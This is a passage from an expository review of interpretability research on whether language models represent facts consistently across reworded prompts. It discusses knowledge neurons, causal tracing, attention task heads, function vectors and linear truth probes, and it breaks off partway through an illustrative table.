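The score also tends to fall as researchers add wordings. If each wording has a list of ten neurons, with five that appear in every list and five that appear in no other, the score for two wordings is 5/15, or 0.33. With ten wordings it is 5/55, or 0.09, so the fact counts as inconsistent even though half of every list is the same. ParaRel has between eight and nine wordings per relation on average, so a low score does not rule out a substantial set of neurons shared by every wording.

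### Erasing the neurons of one wording

Chen and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because they measure the effect on the model's answers. The researchers erased the neurons credited under one wording by setting their weights to zero, then asked for the fact in that wording and in others. In the table for Llama 3 8B, the two damage columns give the share of prompts the model answered incorrectly afterwards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large increase means the erasure damaged the model more generally.

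| Facts | Neurons erased | Damage, same wording | Damage, other wordings | Unrelated prompts unaffected | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with steadily high scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

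For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons credited under one wording caused errors in 34% of cases under that wording but only 4% under the others. The gap was similar in GPT-2 (50% and 9%) and Llama 2 7B (36% and 11%). This is good evidence that the erased neurons mattered more to one wording than to the rest. Choosing neurons for their effect on one prompt can't fully explain the gap, because for consistent facts the erasure did as much damage under the other wordings.

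With the neurons erased, the model still answered correctly 66% of the time under the wording researchers had used to find them, which suggests that other parts of the model also contributed to the answer. It was right 96% of the time under the other wordings, so it could give stable answers to questions whose credited neurons barely overlapped. Low overlap alone therefore cannot explain why a model answers "Paris" to one question and "Lyon" to its paraphrase.

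The experiment also does not show what the neurons stored. A neuron might help the model recognise that "stands in the city of" should be followed by the name of a city. Erasing it would then affect only prompts with that phrase, even if the model stored the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris in one place. Alternatively, the model might store several copies of the link and use a different one for each wording.

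To change the answers under the other wordings, Chen and colleagues erased every neuron on any of the lists. This worked better but more than doubled perplexity and changed the answers to half of the unrelated prompts. They take this damage as further evidence that no small set of neurons holds these facts. But erasing many neurons is likely to harm a model wherever they are. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the harm is specific to the fact.

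The last row of the table is the most interesting for the question of a shared representation. Here the researchers ranked neurons by their scores across all the wordings of a fact, using

0.7 × mean − 0.3 × standard deviation

The formula gives higher scores to neurons that several wordings have in common. For a fact with nine wordings, a neuron that scores 1 under one wording and 0 under the other eight ends up with −0.02, while a neuron that scores 0.3 under all nine gets 0.21. Erasing the chosen neurons did nearly as much damage under the other wordings (0.30) as under the original one (0.34), and did not change most unrelated answers.

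Chen and colleagues present this as support for their view that neurons are specific to questions. But if that were entirely true, there should have been few neurons shared between wordings. The result fits better with each wording using some neurons of its own and some shared ones, with the shared ones important enough that removing them affects several wordings.

The researchers also tried to replace facts instead of erasing them, by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the relevant weights and adding the new one's. In Llama 3 8B, changing the neurons credited with a fact under one wording succeeded for 29% of inconsistent facts when tested with that wording and 8% when tested with the others. In one example, they tried to change the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus's occupation from mayor to general. After they changed the neurons for one wording, the model described him as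 a general when asked in that wording. After they changed the neurons for all the wordings, the model gave him a muddled career that included both military and mayoral posts.

Chen and colleagues propose that attention determines which neurons a model uses for a given wording. They weakened or strengthened the attention scores on the tokens that received the most attention. This considerably changed the activations of the neurons credited with the fact under the current wording, but had little effect on neurons credited under other wordings. Weakening the attention scores also made the correct answer less likely.

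Attention clearly affects these neurons, but it would do so without any selection. The neurons at the end of a prompt depend on attention for any information about the Eiffel Tower, so weakening it would reduce their activations even if every wording used the same ones. A better test of selection would copy the output of attention from one wording into another and see whether the first wording's neurons took over. (Whether the same attention heads do the copying under each wording is a separate question.)

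### How much do the results vary without rewording?

An overlap of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing how much two lists differ when nothing important has changed. We should expect some difference, because a neuron just above the cutoff on one prompt may fall just below it on the next. Redundancy can change the lists more. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "Paris", turning off one makes no difference, so both score close to zero. A slight change that weakens the first neuron could then give the second a high score, although the model has stored nothing new.

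Chen and colleagues do not report a baseline for this variation. To measure one, researchers would have to change something irrelevant, such as an unrelated sentence before the question, and compare the resulting lists, because running the calculation twice on the same prompt gives the same result.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) includes a repeat-measurement baseline, although its models judge texts and do not recall facts. In one task, a model rates a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. The researchers identified the circuit behind these ratings, meaning the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that influence the ratings most. For the baseline, they split the prompts into two random halves, found the top 100 connections for each half, and divided the number of connections found in both sets by the number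 found in at least one. They repeated this ten times.

They then reworded the instructions and compared the new circuit with the original. For example, "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." A more severe rewording also changed labels in the prompt, for instance from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

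| Model and task | Two halves, same wording | Instruction reworded | Instruction reworded and labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 65% | 54% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |

Circuits from two samples of identically worded prompts overlap by 65% on average, compared with less than 7% for random sets of connections. Rewording the instruction lowers the average overlap only slightly, to 62%, so most of the difference between those circuits appears even without rewording. Changing the labels lowers it to 42%, which shows that the method can detect the influence of wording when there is one.

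The baseline is rough because each half contains only half of the sampled prompts. This adds noise and may explain why rewording sometimes appears to increase the overlap. On the similarity task, however, rewording the instruction reduced the overlap by 16 to 18 points. The 65% also can't serve as a baseline for knowledge neurons. Chen and colleagues made each list from a single prompt, so their lists probably vary more than those of Feldhus and colleagues, who combined results from many prompts.

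Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give evidence that single prompts are a noisy source for identifying which of a model's connections matter. One test used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Using one prompt at a time, they picked the 1,000 most influential of the model's 32,491 connections. On average, these recovered less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. The same number of connections, picked using the whole dataset, recovered about 65% of performance overall.

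In one case, the circuit found from a prompt failed to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, but circuits found from other prompts succeeded. Those prompts were different sentences from the same task rather than paraphrases. For multiple-choice exam questions, however, Wu and Barez had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They found one circuit per wording and kept the one that best reproduced Llama 3.2 1B's answer to the original question. With 5,000 connections (1.3% of the total), the circuits they kept scored about 0.6 on average, where 1 matches the full model's performance. Circuits found from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 connections to score as well.

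A list of components found under one wording can explain the answer to another wording better than that wording's own list. When that happens, a difference between the lists does not show that the model worked differently. However, choosing the best of ten circuits favours lucky ones, and averaging the scores across wordings did no better than using the original wording alone. In one example from the task with names, Wu and Barez looked for connections shared by all the circuits, each of which had 500. They found 66, plus another 23 that were missing only from the circuit found with the original prompt.

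### Causal tracing and its layers

Causal tracing credits a place in the model's computation instead of a set of neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Niu and colleagues describe three runs, to which the following example adds invented probabilities:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80. Researchers record every hidden state.
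2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for the subject, "Eiffel Tower". The probability of "Paris" falls to 0.05.
3. They repeat the corrupted run but restore one clean hidden state, such as the one at "Tower" in layer 15. The probability rises to 0.45.

The indirect effect of that state is 0.45 − 0.05, or 0.40. Researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to see which states matter most. They can also restore only the output of an MLP block or of attention. Averaging over many facts, Meng and colleagues found that MLP blocks mattered most in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, while attention mattered most in late layers at the end of the prompt. They inferred that the MLP blocks recall the fact and attention later copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

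Niu and colleagues point out that many individual facts do not follow this average pattern, and that late MLP blocks have a weaker but visible effect even in the average. The two peaks are also harder to separate under some wordings, such as "Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?", where the last token of the subject is almost at the end of the prompt.

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on different wordings of the same fact. Their tool reports the layer that a trace identifies for each prompt.

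| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

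They conclude that causal tracing may not be able to assign a fact to a single layer. This matters because some editing methods use causal tracing to decide which layer to change. But when the researchers tried other facts, the layers tended to fall in a similar region of the model. The examples are few, and not all are strict paraphrases, since the third prompt could reasonably end in "France".

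The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the hidden states at those tokens are identical in the two clean runs. If the model retrieves "Paris" while processing "Tower", it must do so in the same way both times. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from the words after the subject or from the random noise in the corrupted run. This means the traced layer can shift even when the processing of the subject has not changed.

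Other words in a prompt can also suggest the answer. Benz and colleagues used the logit lens on the first two Space Needle prompts and found "Seattle" among the top ten words as early as layers 3 and 2, respectively. They think the model associates "downtown" with Seattle, because this early signal disappeared in the prompt that mentions downtown before the Space Needle.

### Recalling under one wording and guessing under another

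A trace may also change because the model has switched from recalling the fact to guessing. Saynova and colleagues found that recall and guesses depend on different MLP blocks. They counted a prediction as a guess if it appeared among the model's top three answers for fewer than five paraphrases, so their guesses are answers that depend on the wording. When they blocked attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to about 80% for recalled facts but only about 40% for guesses.

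These differences were regular enough that a small classifier, given only the traces, could usually tell whether a prediction came from recall, a shortcut, a guess or ordinary text that did not call for a fact. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance.

Suppose a model recalls a person's birthplace after "was born in" but guesses after "is native to". The two prompts would have different traces, and probably different knowledge neurons, even if the model had stored the birthplace only once. Mixing such pairs with pairs where the model recalled the fact both times would make facts look less consistently stored than they are. Even when a model answers correctly, it may not have recalled the fact. Chen and colleagues' data include "Fiat Grande Punto is produced by", which a model can complete by copying the first word.

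Averaging over different kinds of examples can also hide differences between them. Saynova and colleagues averaged the traces of 330 recalled facts, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The average had the familiar peak in the middle MLP blocks, although 67% of the examples were not recall. Two sets of wordings could therefore have the same average trace even if the model guessed more often on one of them. They did not compare traces across wordings of a single fact, so it remains unclear how often models switch from recall to guessing when a fact is reworded.

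### Two ways of knowing the current year

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of separate mechanisms in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They inferred which year a model treats as current both by asking it directly and by giving it prompts such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2050 there" to find the year at which it switched from past-tense verbs to present and future ones. After fine-tuning, both methods gave a result within a year of the end of the model's training data.

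The mechanisms differed despite this agreement. In OLMo2-7B, the choice of tense depended on the hidden state at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Replacing that state's component along a single direction with the one from a prompt about another year could change the tense. The researchers found no equally consistent location for the direct questions.

They also edited the weights of the smaller OLMo2-1B to change the current year to 2058. An edit aimed at the direct answer changed it to 2058 but left the year implied by verb tense at 2022. An edit aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to 2060 but left the direct answer at 2023. Each edit changed its target and hardly affected the other result, which is much stronger evidence of separate storage than a low overlap between lists of neurons. But the two tasks are not paraphrases, since choosing "was" over "will" does not state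 what year it is.

The direct questions are closer to paraphrases. Van Adrichem and colleagues used "What is the current year?", "What is the date today?", "Current year:" and "Date today:". They made ten versions of each by putting two worked examples in front of it. They then switched off attention or the MLP blocks at one token, five layers at a time, and measured the effect on the predicted year. The influential tokens and layers were fairly stable across the ten versions of one wording, but differed between the four wordings.

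The ten versions repeat the measurement, so the difference between wordings is more convincing than it would be from single prompts. But the evidence covers only four wordings in one model, and two of them ask for a date instead of a year. The first token was often the most influential even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is. The current year is also an unusual fact because it has no subject like "Eiffel Tower" whose tokens could lead different wordings to the same stored record.

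## Why can a rewording change the answer when the model reuses the same components?

A model can use the same attention heads and MLP blocks for two wordings of a question and still give different answers. A head may contribute more strongly for one wording than for the other, or it may output something different.

### Recall in three steps

The usual account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied a 48-layer GPT-2 model and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe three steps:

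1. In the early layers, MLP blocks add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state.

The first step gathers far more information than the prompt requires. Under the logit lens, GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring words at each layer, leaving out common words, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose to almost half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

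To find out when information reaches the end of the prompt, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

For the third step, they applied the logit lens to what attention added at the last token. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the answer the model eventually gave, compared with 31.3% for the MLP blocks. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting one attribute from many.

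This account does not fit every prompt. In almost a third of GPT-2's correct answers, attention did not put the answer first at any layer. The GPT-2 prompts also appear to be the test set in which Saynova and colleagues attributed many correct answers to shortcuts. The steps may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks play a key role in GPT-type models, but reports that attention matters more in Qwen models.

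More than one set of layers can also carry out the first step. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that a subject must pass through before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let a few chosen layers process Merkel's hidden states and filled the layers in between with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it could do without the skipped layers. In their illustration, layers 4 and 8 are enough to get "German".

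Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. The alternatives were longer and deeper than the sets the models normally used. This redundancy could let a model use different layers to reach the same attribute when the wording changes. But Hochman and colleagues found the alternatives by intervening on a single prompt, so it is unclear whether rewording alone would make a model switch to another set.

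### Where a change of wording can enter

Rewording can affect the first step only if it changes what comes before the subject. In "Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?", for example, the relation comes first and could influence what the model gathers about the tower. Word order may also change where recall takes place. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models also retrieved attributes at the relation tokens and at the end of the prompt when the relation followed the subject.

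Wording affects the second step more directly, because the model can identify the requested relation only from the wording. "Is located in the city of" clearly calls for a city, while "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" could call for a city, a country or a street address. Even when two phrases mean exactly the same thing, one may have been common in the training data and the other rare.

The third step starts from the state at the last token, which can differ between paraphrases simply because they call for different forms of answer.

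All of these changes can happen while the stored fact stays the same. Suppose a wording signals the relation with strength t, "Paris" scores 2t, and "Lyon" always scores 1 because the model associates the tower with France and France with Lyon. When t is 0.8, "Paris" scores 1.6 and the model answers "Paris", but when t is 0.4, "Paris" scores only 0.8 and the model answers "Lyon". The same components handle both prompts, and a small change in t around 0.5 can reverse the answer.

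### Attention heads that name the task

The numbers in that example are invented, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a similar mechanism in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They compared instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with lists of examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:") on 17 tasks, using 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Eight of the tasks ask for facts, such as a country's currency or a product's maker. The others include antonyms, plurals and translation. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, and for antonyms it varied by up to a factor of four in Llama-3.1-8B.

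The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and noticed that some outputs described the task. These are examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the source of their main results:

| Prompt | Head | High-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
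| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |

They call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a prompt if its ten highest-scoring words include at least one from a list of words that describe the task, such as "city" and "capital". It qualifies for a style of prompt if it qualifies for at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Retrieval heads have to meet the same thresholds, but with the correct answer ("Tokyo") instead of a task word.

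On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of the task heads for a given task, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. Unrelated tasks often used different heads. The thresholds are loose. A head could also output "cities" after an instruction just because the instruction contains the word "city", but the same head outputs "cities" after the example prompts, which contain only names. When three other language models wrote the lists of task words, the resulting set of heads was comparable.

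Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the heads do the same job under each wording, which overlap alone does not show. They averaged the output of each task head over many prompts for the same task. An average over Japan, Peru and France should retain "capital city" but not "Tokyo". They then scaled the averages and inserted them into prompts such as "Japan:", which give no task.

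Averages from five differently worded instructions and from the example prompts raised accuracy by similar amounts, but averages from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not. The five instructions are close to paraphrases of one another ("What is the capital of the country?", "What capital city does this country have?"), whereas a list of examples differs from an instruction in much more than wording.

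The heads accounted for anywhere from about 10% of performance on some tasks to 90% on others. On tasks with two steps, such as finding the capital of the country that contains a given park, activating the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance. Other components must also carry information about the task. Some may carry it in a form that the logit lens cannot convert into words, so this search would have missed them.

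### Weak signals and competing tasks

Prompts that led to correct answers generally activated more of the shared task heads than prompts that failed, and the heads' outputs were larger. Adding examples to a prompt had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active task heads or the size of their outputs. These are only correlations, and adding examples also changes many other things inside a model.

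To test for a causal effect, Yang and colleagues took prompts the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from prompts it had answered correctly. This corrected some of the failures, though they give no overall percentage. It also led more retrieval heads to output the correct answer and raised the score each gave it.

This is fairly good evidence that the model had stored those facts, because the researchers supplied only a stronger signal for the task, so the answer had to come from elsewhere in the model. The argument is weaker for tasks with few possible answers. One task is to identify whether a musician plays the guitar, piano, violin or trumpet, and almost any disturbance to the model will sometimes turn a wrong answer into the right one.

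The remaining failures could have several causes. The model may never have learned the fact, or other heads may have carried the wrong task. The subject's state may also have lacked the right attribute, in which case a stronger request for it would not help.

When the signal for the task is weak, something else determines the answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. When asked which company made it, the model sometimes gives the film's title instead of "Dodge", probably because the car's name is closely associated with the film's.

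A prompt can also activate a second task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model outputs "America". North Korea is both the maker and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile, so the second example fits either relation. Ambiguous examples like this activated fewer of the heads for naming a producer than clear examples such as "Gmail: Google", and activated them more weakly. They also activated the heads for naming a country more strongly.

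The same thing happened in a task that involves no stored facts, picking the even number from a pair. When the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model was right 94% of the time. When the second example was [4, 3] → 4 instead, its accuracy fell to 0%. However, "pick the first number" fits those examples just as well as "pick the even number", so the model's answers were not clearly errors.

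Much the same is true of some apparent failures under rewording. A model can correctly answer "Paris" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in and "France" when asked only where it is. A strict paraphrase doesn't give a careful reader this choice, but it might still activate a second relation in a model, for example if a phrase like "is native to" usually introduces a country in the training data. Yang and colleagues did not test for competition between paraphrases, however.

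### Function vectors and the role of format

An earlier study had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about instructions and examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used function vectors, a method that Todd and colleagues had introduced in 2024. A function vector is a single vector that makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to a hidden state. For example prompts, they build one as follows:

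1. Run the model on intact examples ("Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:") and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task.
3. Insert one head's average output into the shuffled run and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Add together the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect.

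Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions by replacing the shuffled examples with text that did not describe the task. In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the top attention heads for instructions and for examples were mostly different. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B.

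Four shared heads out of 20 is a small overlap, but well above chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average (20 × 20 / 1,024). Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, as it would if they carried different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

The two studies can both be right because they selected heads in different ways. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they improved the answer. Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output reads as a description of the task, regardless of their effect on the answer. When Yang and colleagues compared their task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the top 20 function-vector heads, they found largely separate sets. A model has to infer the task from examples but can take it directly from an instruction,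 so it may well need different heads to identify the task and still use common heads to represent it. Neither study traced how one set of heads affects the other, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Davidson and colleagues also note that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method failed to find.

Their results also suggest that rewording an instruction matters less than replacing it with examples. The top heads hardly changed between short and long instructions. In the heads that instructions and examples shared, the outputs for short and long instructions were more similar to each other than to the outputs for examples.

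Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show that the same heads can also produce different outputs for the same task. They tested seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They chose function-vector heads by their average effect across all the formats, so every format used the same heads. Even so, a relation's function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to its vector from multiple choice.

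They then looked for heads whose outputs grouped by relation whatever the format, and added those outputs together to make what they call concept vectors. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common. The next table shows what each vector did in one example from Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers added vectors from antonym prompts in each format while the model was completing "salty" in an English prompt. The numbers are increases in probability for the word or token that gained most.

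| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | sweet, +56 points | sweet, +49 points |
| French, open question | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | sweet, +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | sweet, +35 points |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the relation. In the last row, it mostly made the model start writing a multiple-choice answer. The concept vectors were more stable, but across the whole study their effects were smaller than the function vector's when the formats matched.

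So a model can represent a relation in a way that barely depends on format and still rely more on components that do depend on it. Switching from an open question to multiple choice is a far more drastic change than paraphrasing, and translation is a separate case. But the results show why finding the same heads at work in two prompts is not enough to show that the model will answer both the same way. If the outputs of those heads mix the relation with the form of the prompt, rewording could change the answer without changing which heads matter.

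### Do the two runs part in the late layers?

If a rewording only affects the later steps, the internal preferences for the two prompts should look alike at first and then separate. Yu and colleagues, who trained a model to write paraphrases that cause errors, looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B. At every layer, they used the logit lens to compute

log p(correct) − log p(wrong)

where the two probabilities are for the first token of the correct answer and the first token of the wrong answer that the paraphrase produced. If the lens gives "Greek" a probability of 0.20 and "English" 0.05, the difference is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is −1.4.

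In the early and middle layers, the original question and its paraphrase gave similar values. In later layers, the original moved towards the correct answer and the paraphrase towards the wrong one. Yu and colleagues conclude that these failures involve a late change of preference, not a complete breakdown in how the model processes the words.

They show only four cases, however, one in the main text and three in an appendix. Two of the appendix cases reword the same question, whose correct answer is "Greek". The model answered "film" to one paraphrase and "English" to the other. In the third appendix case, it answered "unknown" instead of "Spanish". Yu and colleagues present the cases as diagnostic evidence, not as proof of a cause.

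The separation was also bound to appear, because they chose questions that the model answered correctly in the original wording and incorrectly in the paraphrase. The two runs therefore had to favour different words by the end. Only the timing of the separation is informative, and the logit lens measures it unreliably. Geva and colleagues note that converting hidden states into word scores is only approximate, especially in early layers. Two states could already differ in a way that will decide the answer while the lens gives similar scores for both.

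Yu and colleagues also measured distances between hidden states halfway through the model. When they joined each question to the model's answer, the states for failing paraphrases were further from the original's than those for successful ones. But a failing paraphrase and its original are joined to different answers, so the greater distance is weak evidence of how the model processed the question alone.

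### Answers with a common centre

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) followed the last token's state through the layers without the logit lens, and on many more questions. The 2,256 questions have only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so each is the answer to many questions. Every question has up to three wordings. For example, a language model reworded the plain version "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" as "Hi, I'd appreciate knowing which country Aníbal Ponce is a citizen of, if possible?"

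Rana computed a centre for each answer at each layer by averaging the states of all the questions to which a model gave that answer, right or wrong. Rana then took questions about other subjects and checked whether each state was closest to the centre of the answer the model went on to give, comparing only answers of the same kind. Rana first rescaled the states to keep a few very large dimensions from dominating every distance.

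In all four models, the share of questions that passed this test jumped at a single layer. The last two rows of the table are from a layer 90% of the way through the model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the jump | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| Answer readable one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Answer readable at the jump | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
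| Answer readable for rewordings, using centres from plain questions | 94% | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Wrong answers corrected by moving the state | 97% | 94% | 97% | 83% |

With randomly reassigned answers, 6% to 8% of questions passed. When the test used spelling alone, without the model, 11% to 18% passed. The figures for rewordings are almost the same as for the full set of wordings (94%, 90%, 92% and 86%). A centre built from questions about people also identified the same country in questions about towns and films. Late in the model, then, the state that leads to "Argentina" has much the same form however the question is worded.

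Rana grouped questions by the model's answer, though, so this invariance applies to the answer rather than the fact. If one wording of a question about the Eiffel Tower yields "Paris" and another yields "Lyon", the two states will most likely lie near different centres, and each will count as a success in the test. The result therefore doesn't show that the "Lyon" run contains "Paris" in any form. It suggests that the runs often diverge by the middle or later-middle layers, where the answer becomes readable. That may be earlier than Yu and colleagues' cases imply, although the jump came latest in Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to the same family as the model they studied.

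The last row of the table comes from an intervention. For a question that a model had answered incorrectly, Rana replaced the state h at the last token with

h + (c_right − c_given)

where c_right is the centre of the right answer and c_given is the centre of the answer the model gave. If the model had answered "Chile" for Ponce, this would move the state from Chile's centre towards Argentina's. At 90% of depth, it produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases. A random move of the same length did so in only 2% to 4%.

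Before the jump, moving the state towards the right centre corrected at most 1% of wrong answers, and larger moves helped little. In Llama-3.2-1B, an early move equal to 44% of the state's length corrected no more than 4%, the same as a random move of that size. Rana suggests that anything researchers add to the last token early on may be overwritten when the answer arrives from elsewhere in the prompt. This explanation fits the third step in Geva and colleagues' account, but Rana did not test it.

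The 97% is weak evidence that Llama-3.1-8B had stored nearly all of the facts it got wrong, because moves towards a random third answer of the same kind also worked in 82% to 95% of cases. Rana could have made the model say that Ponce was a citizen of Japan almost as easily. The move supplies the answer, so it would work even if the model had never stored the fact. Yang and colleagues' repairs are better evidence of storage because they supply only the task.

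Rana's "near misses" are more informative about what the model had available. These are questions that a model gets wrong in open form but right as multiple choice in at least three of four orders of the options. They made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers in the three larger models, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. At the layer of the jump, the centre of the right answer had a median rank among the possible answers of 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and between 4 and 8 for the other wrong answers.

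In many near misses, the right answer was therefore among the leading candidates when an answer first became readable, but the model gave a different one. A small difference in how strongly a wording signals the relation could plausibly change which candidate the model gives. But multiple choice shows the model the right answer, which an ordinary paraphrase does not, and a model can pick "Argentina" from four options just because a name sounds Spanish.

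## When a truth probe fails on a new wording, is the probe or the model at fault?

Researchers train truth probes on complete statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", instead of questions. Both sentences are grammatical and name a city, so if the model's hidden states for them differ in a way that tracks truth, the model has probably learned something about the tower. Similar hidden states for two wordings of the same statement would not show this.

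If a model represents a fact the same way however it is worded, a probe trained on one wording should work on others, but several probes have failed to. The model may not represent the fact when the wording changes, or the probe may have relied on something other than truth.

### Transfer and separability

A linear probe gives each hidden state h a probability of belonging to a true statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

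p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where μ is the average hidden state in the training data and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training sets the vector w, the truth direction, so that true statements score high and false ones low. The usual measure of success is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. An AUC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

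In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one wording and apply it unchanged to another. In a separability test, they train a new probe on the second wording and test it on other statements in that wording. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose each hidden state consists of only two numbers. The first is positive when the statement is true. The second is positive when the statement names the tower and the city it is actually in, even if the statement contains "not".

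| Statement | Truth | Names match | Score, w = (1, 3) | Score, w = (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) | 1 | 3 | 10 | −8 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome (false) | −1 | −3 | −10 | 8 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome (true) | 1 | −3 | −8 | 10 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris (false) | −1 | 3 | 8 | −10 |

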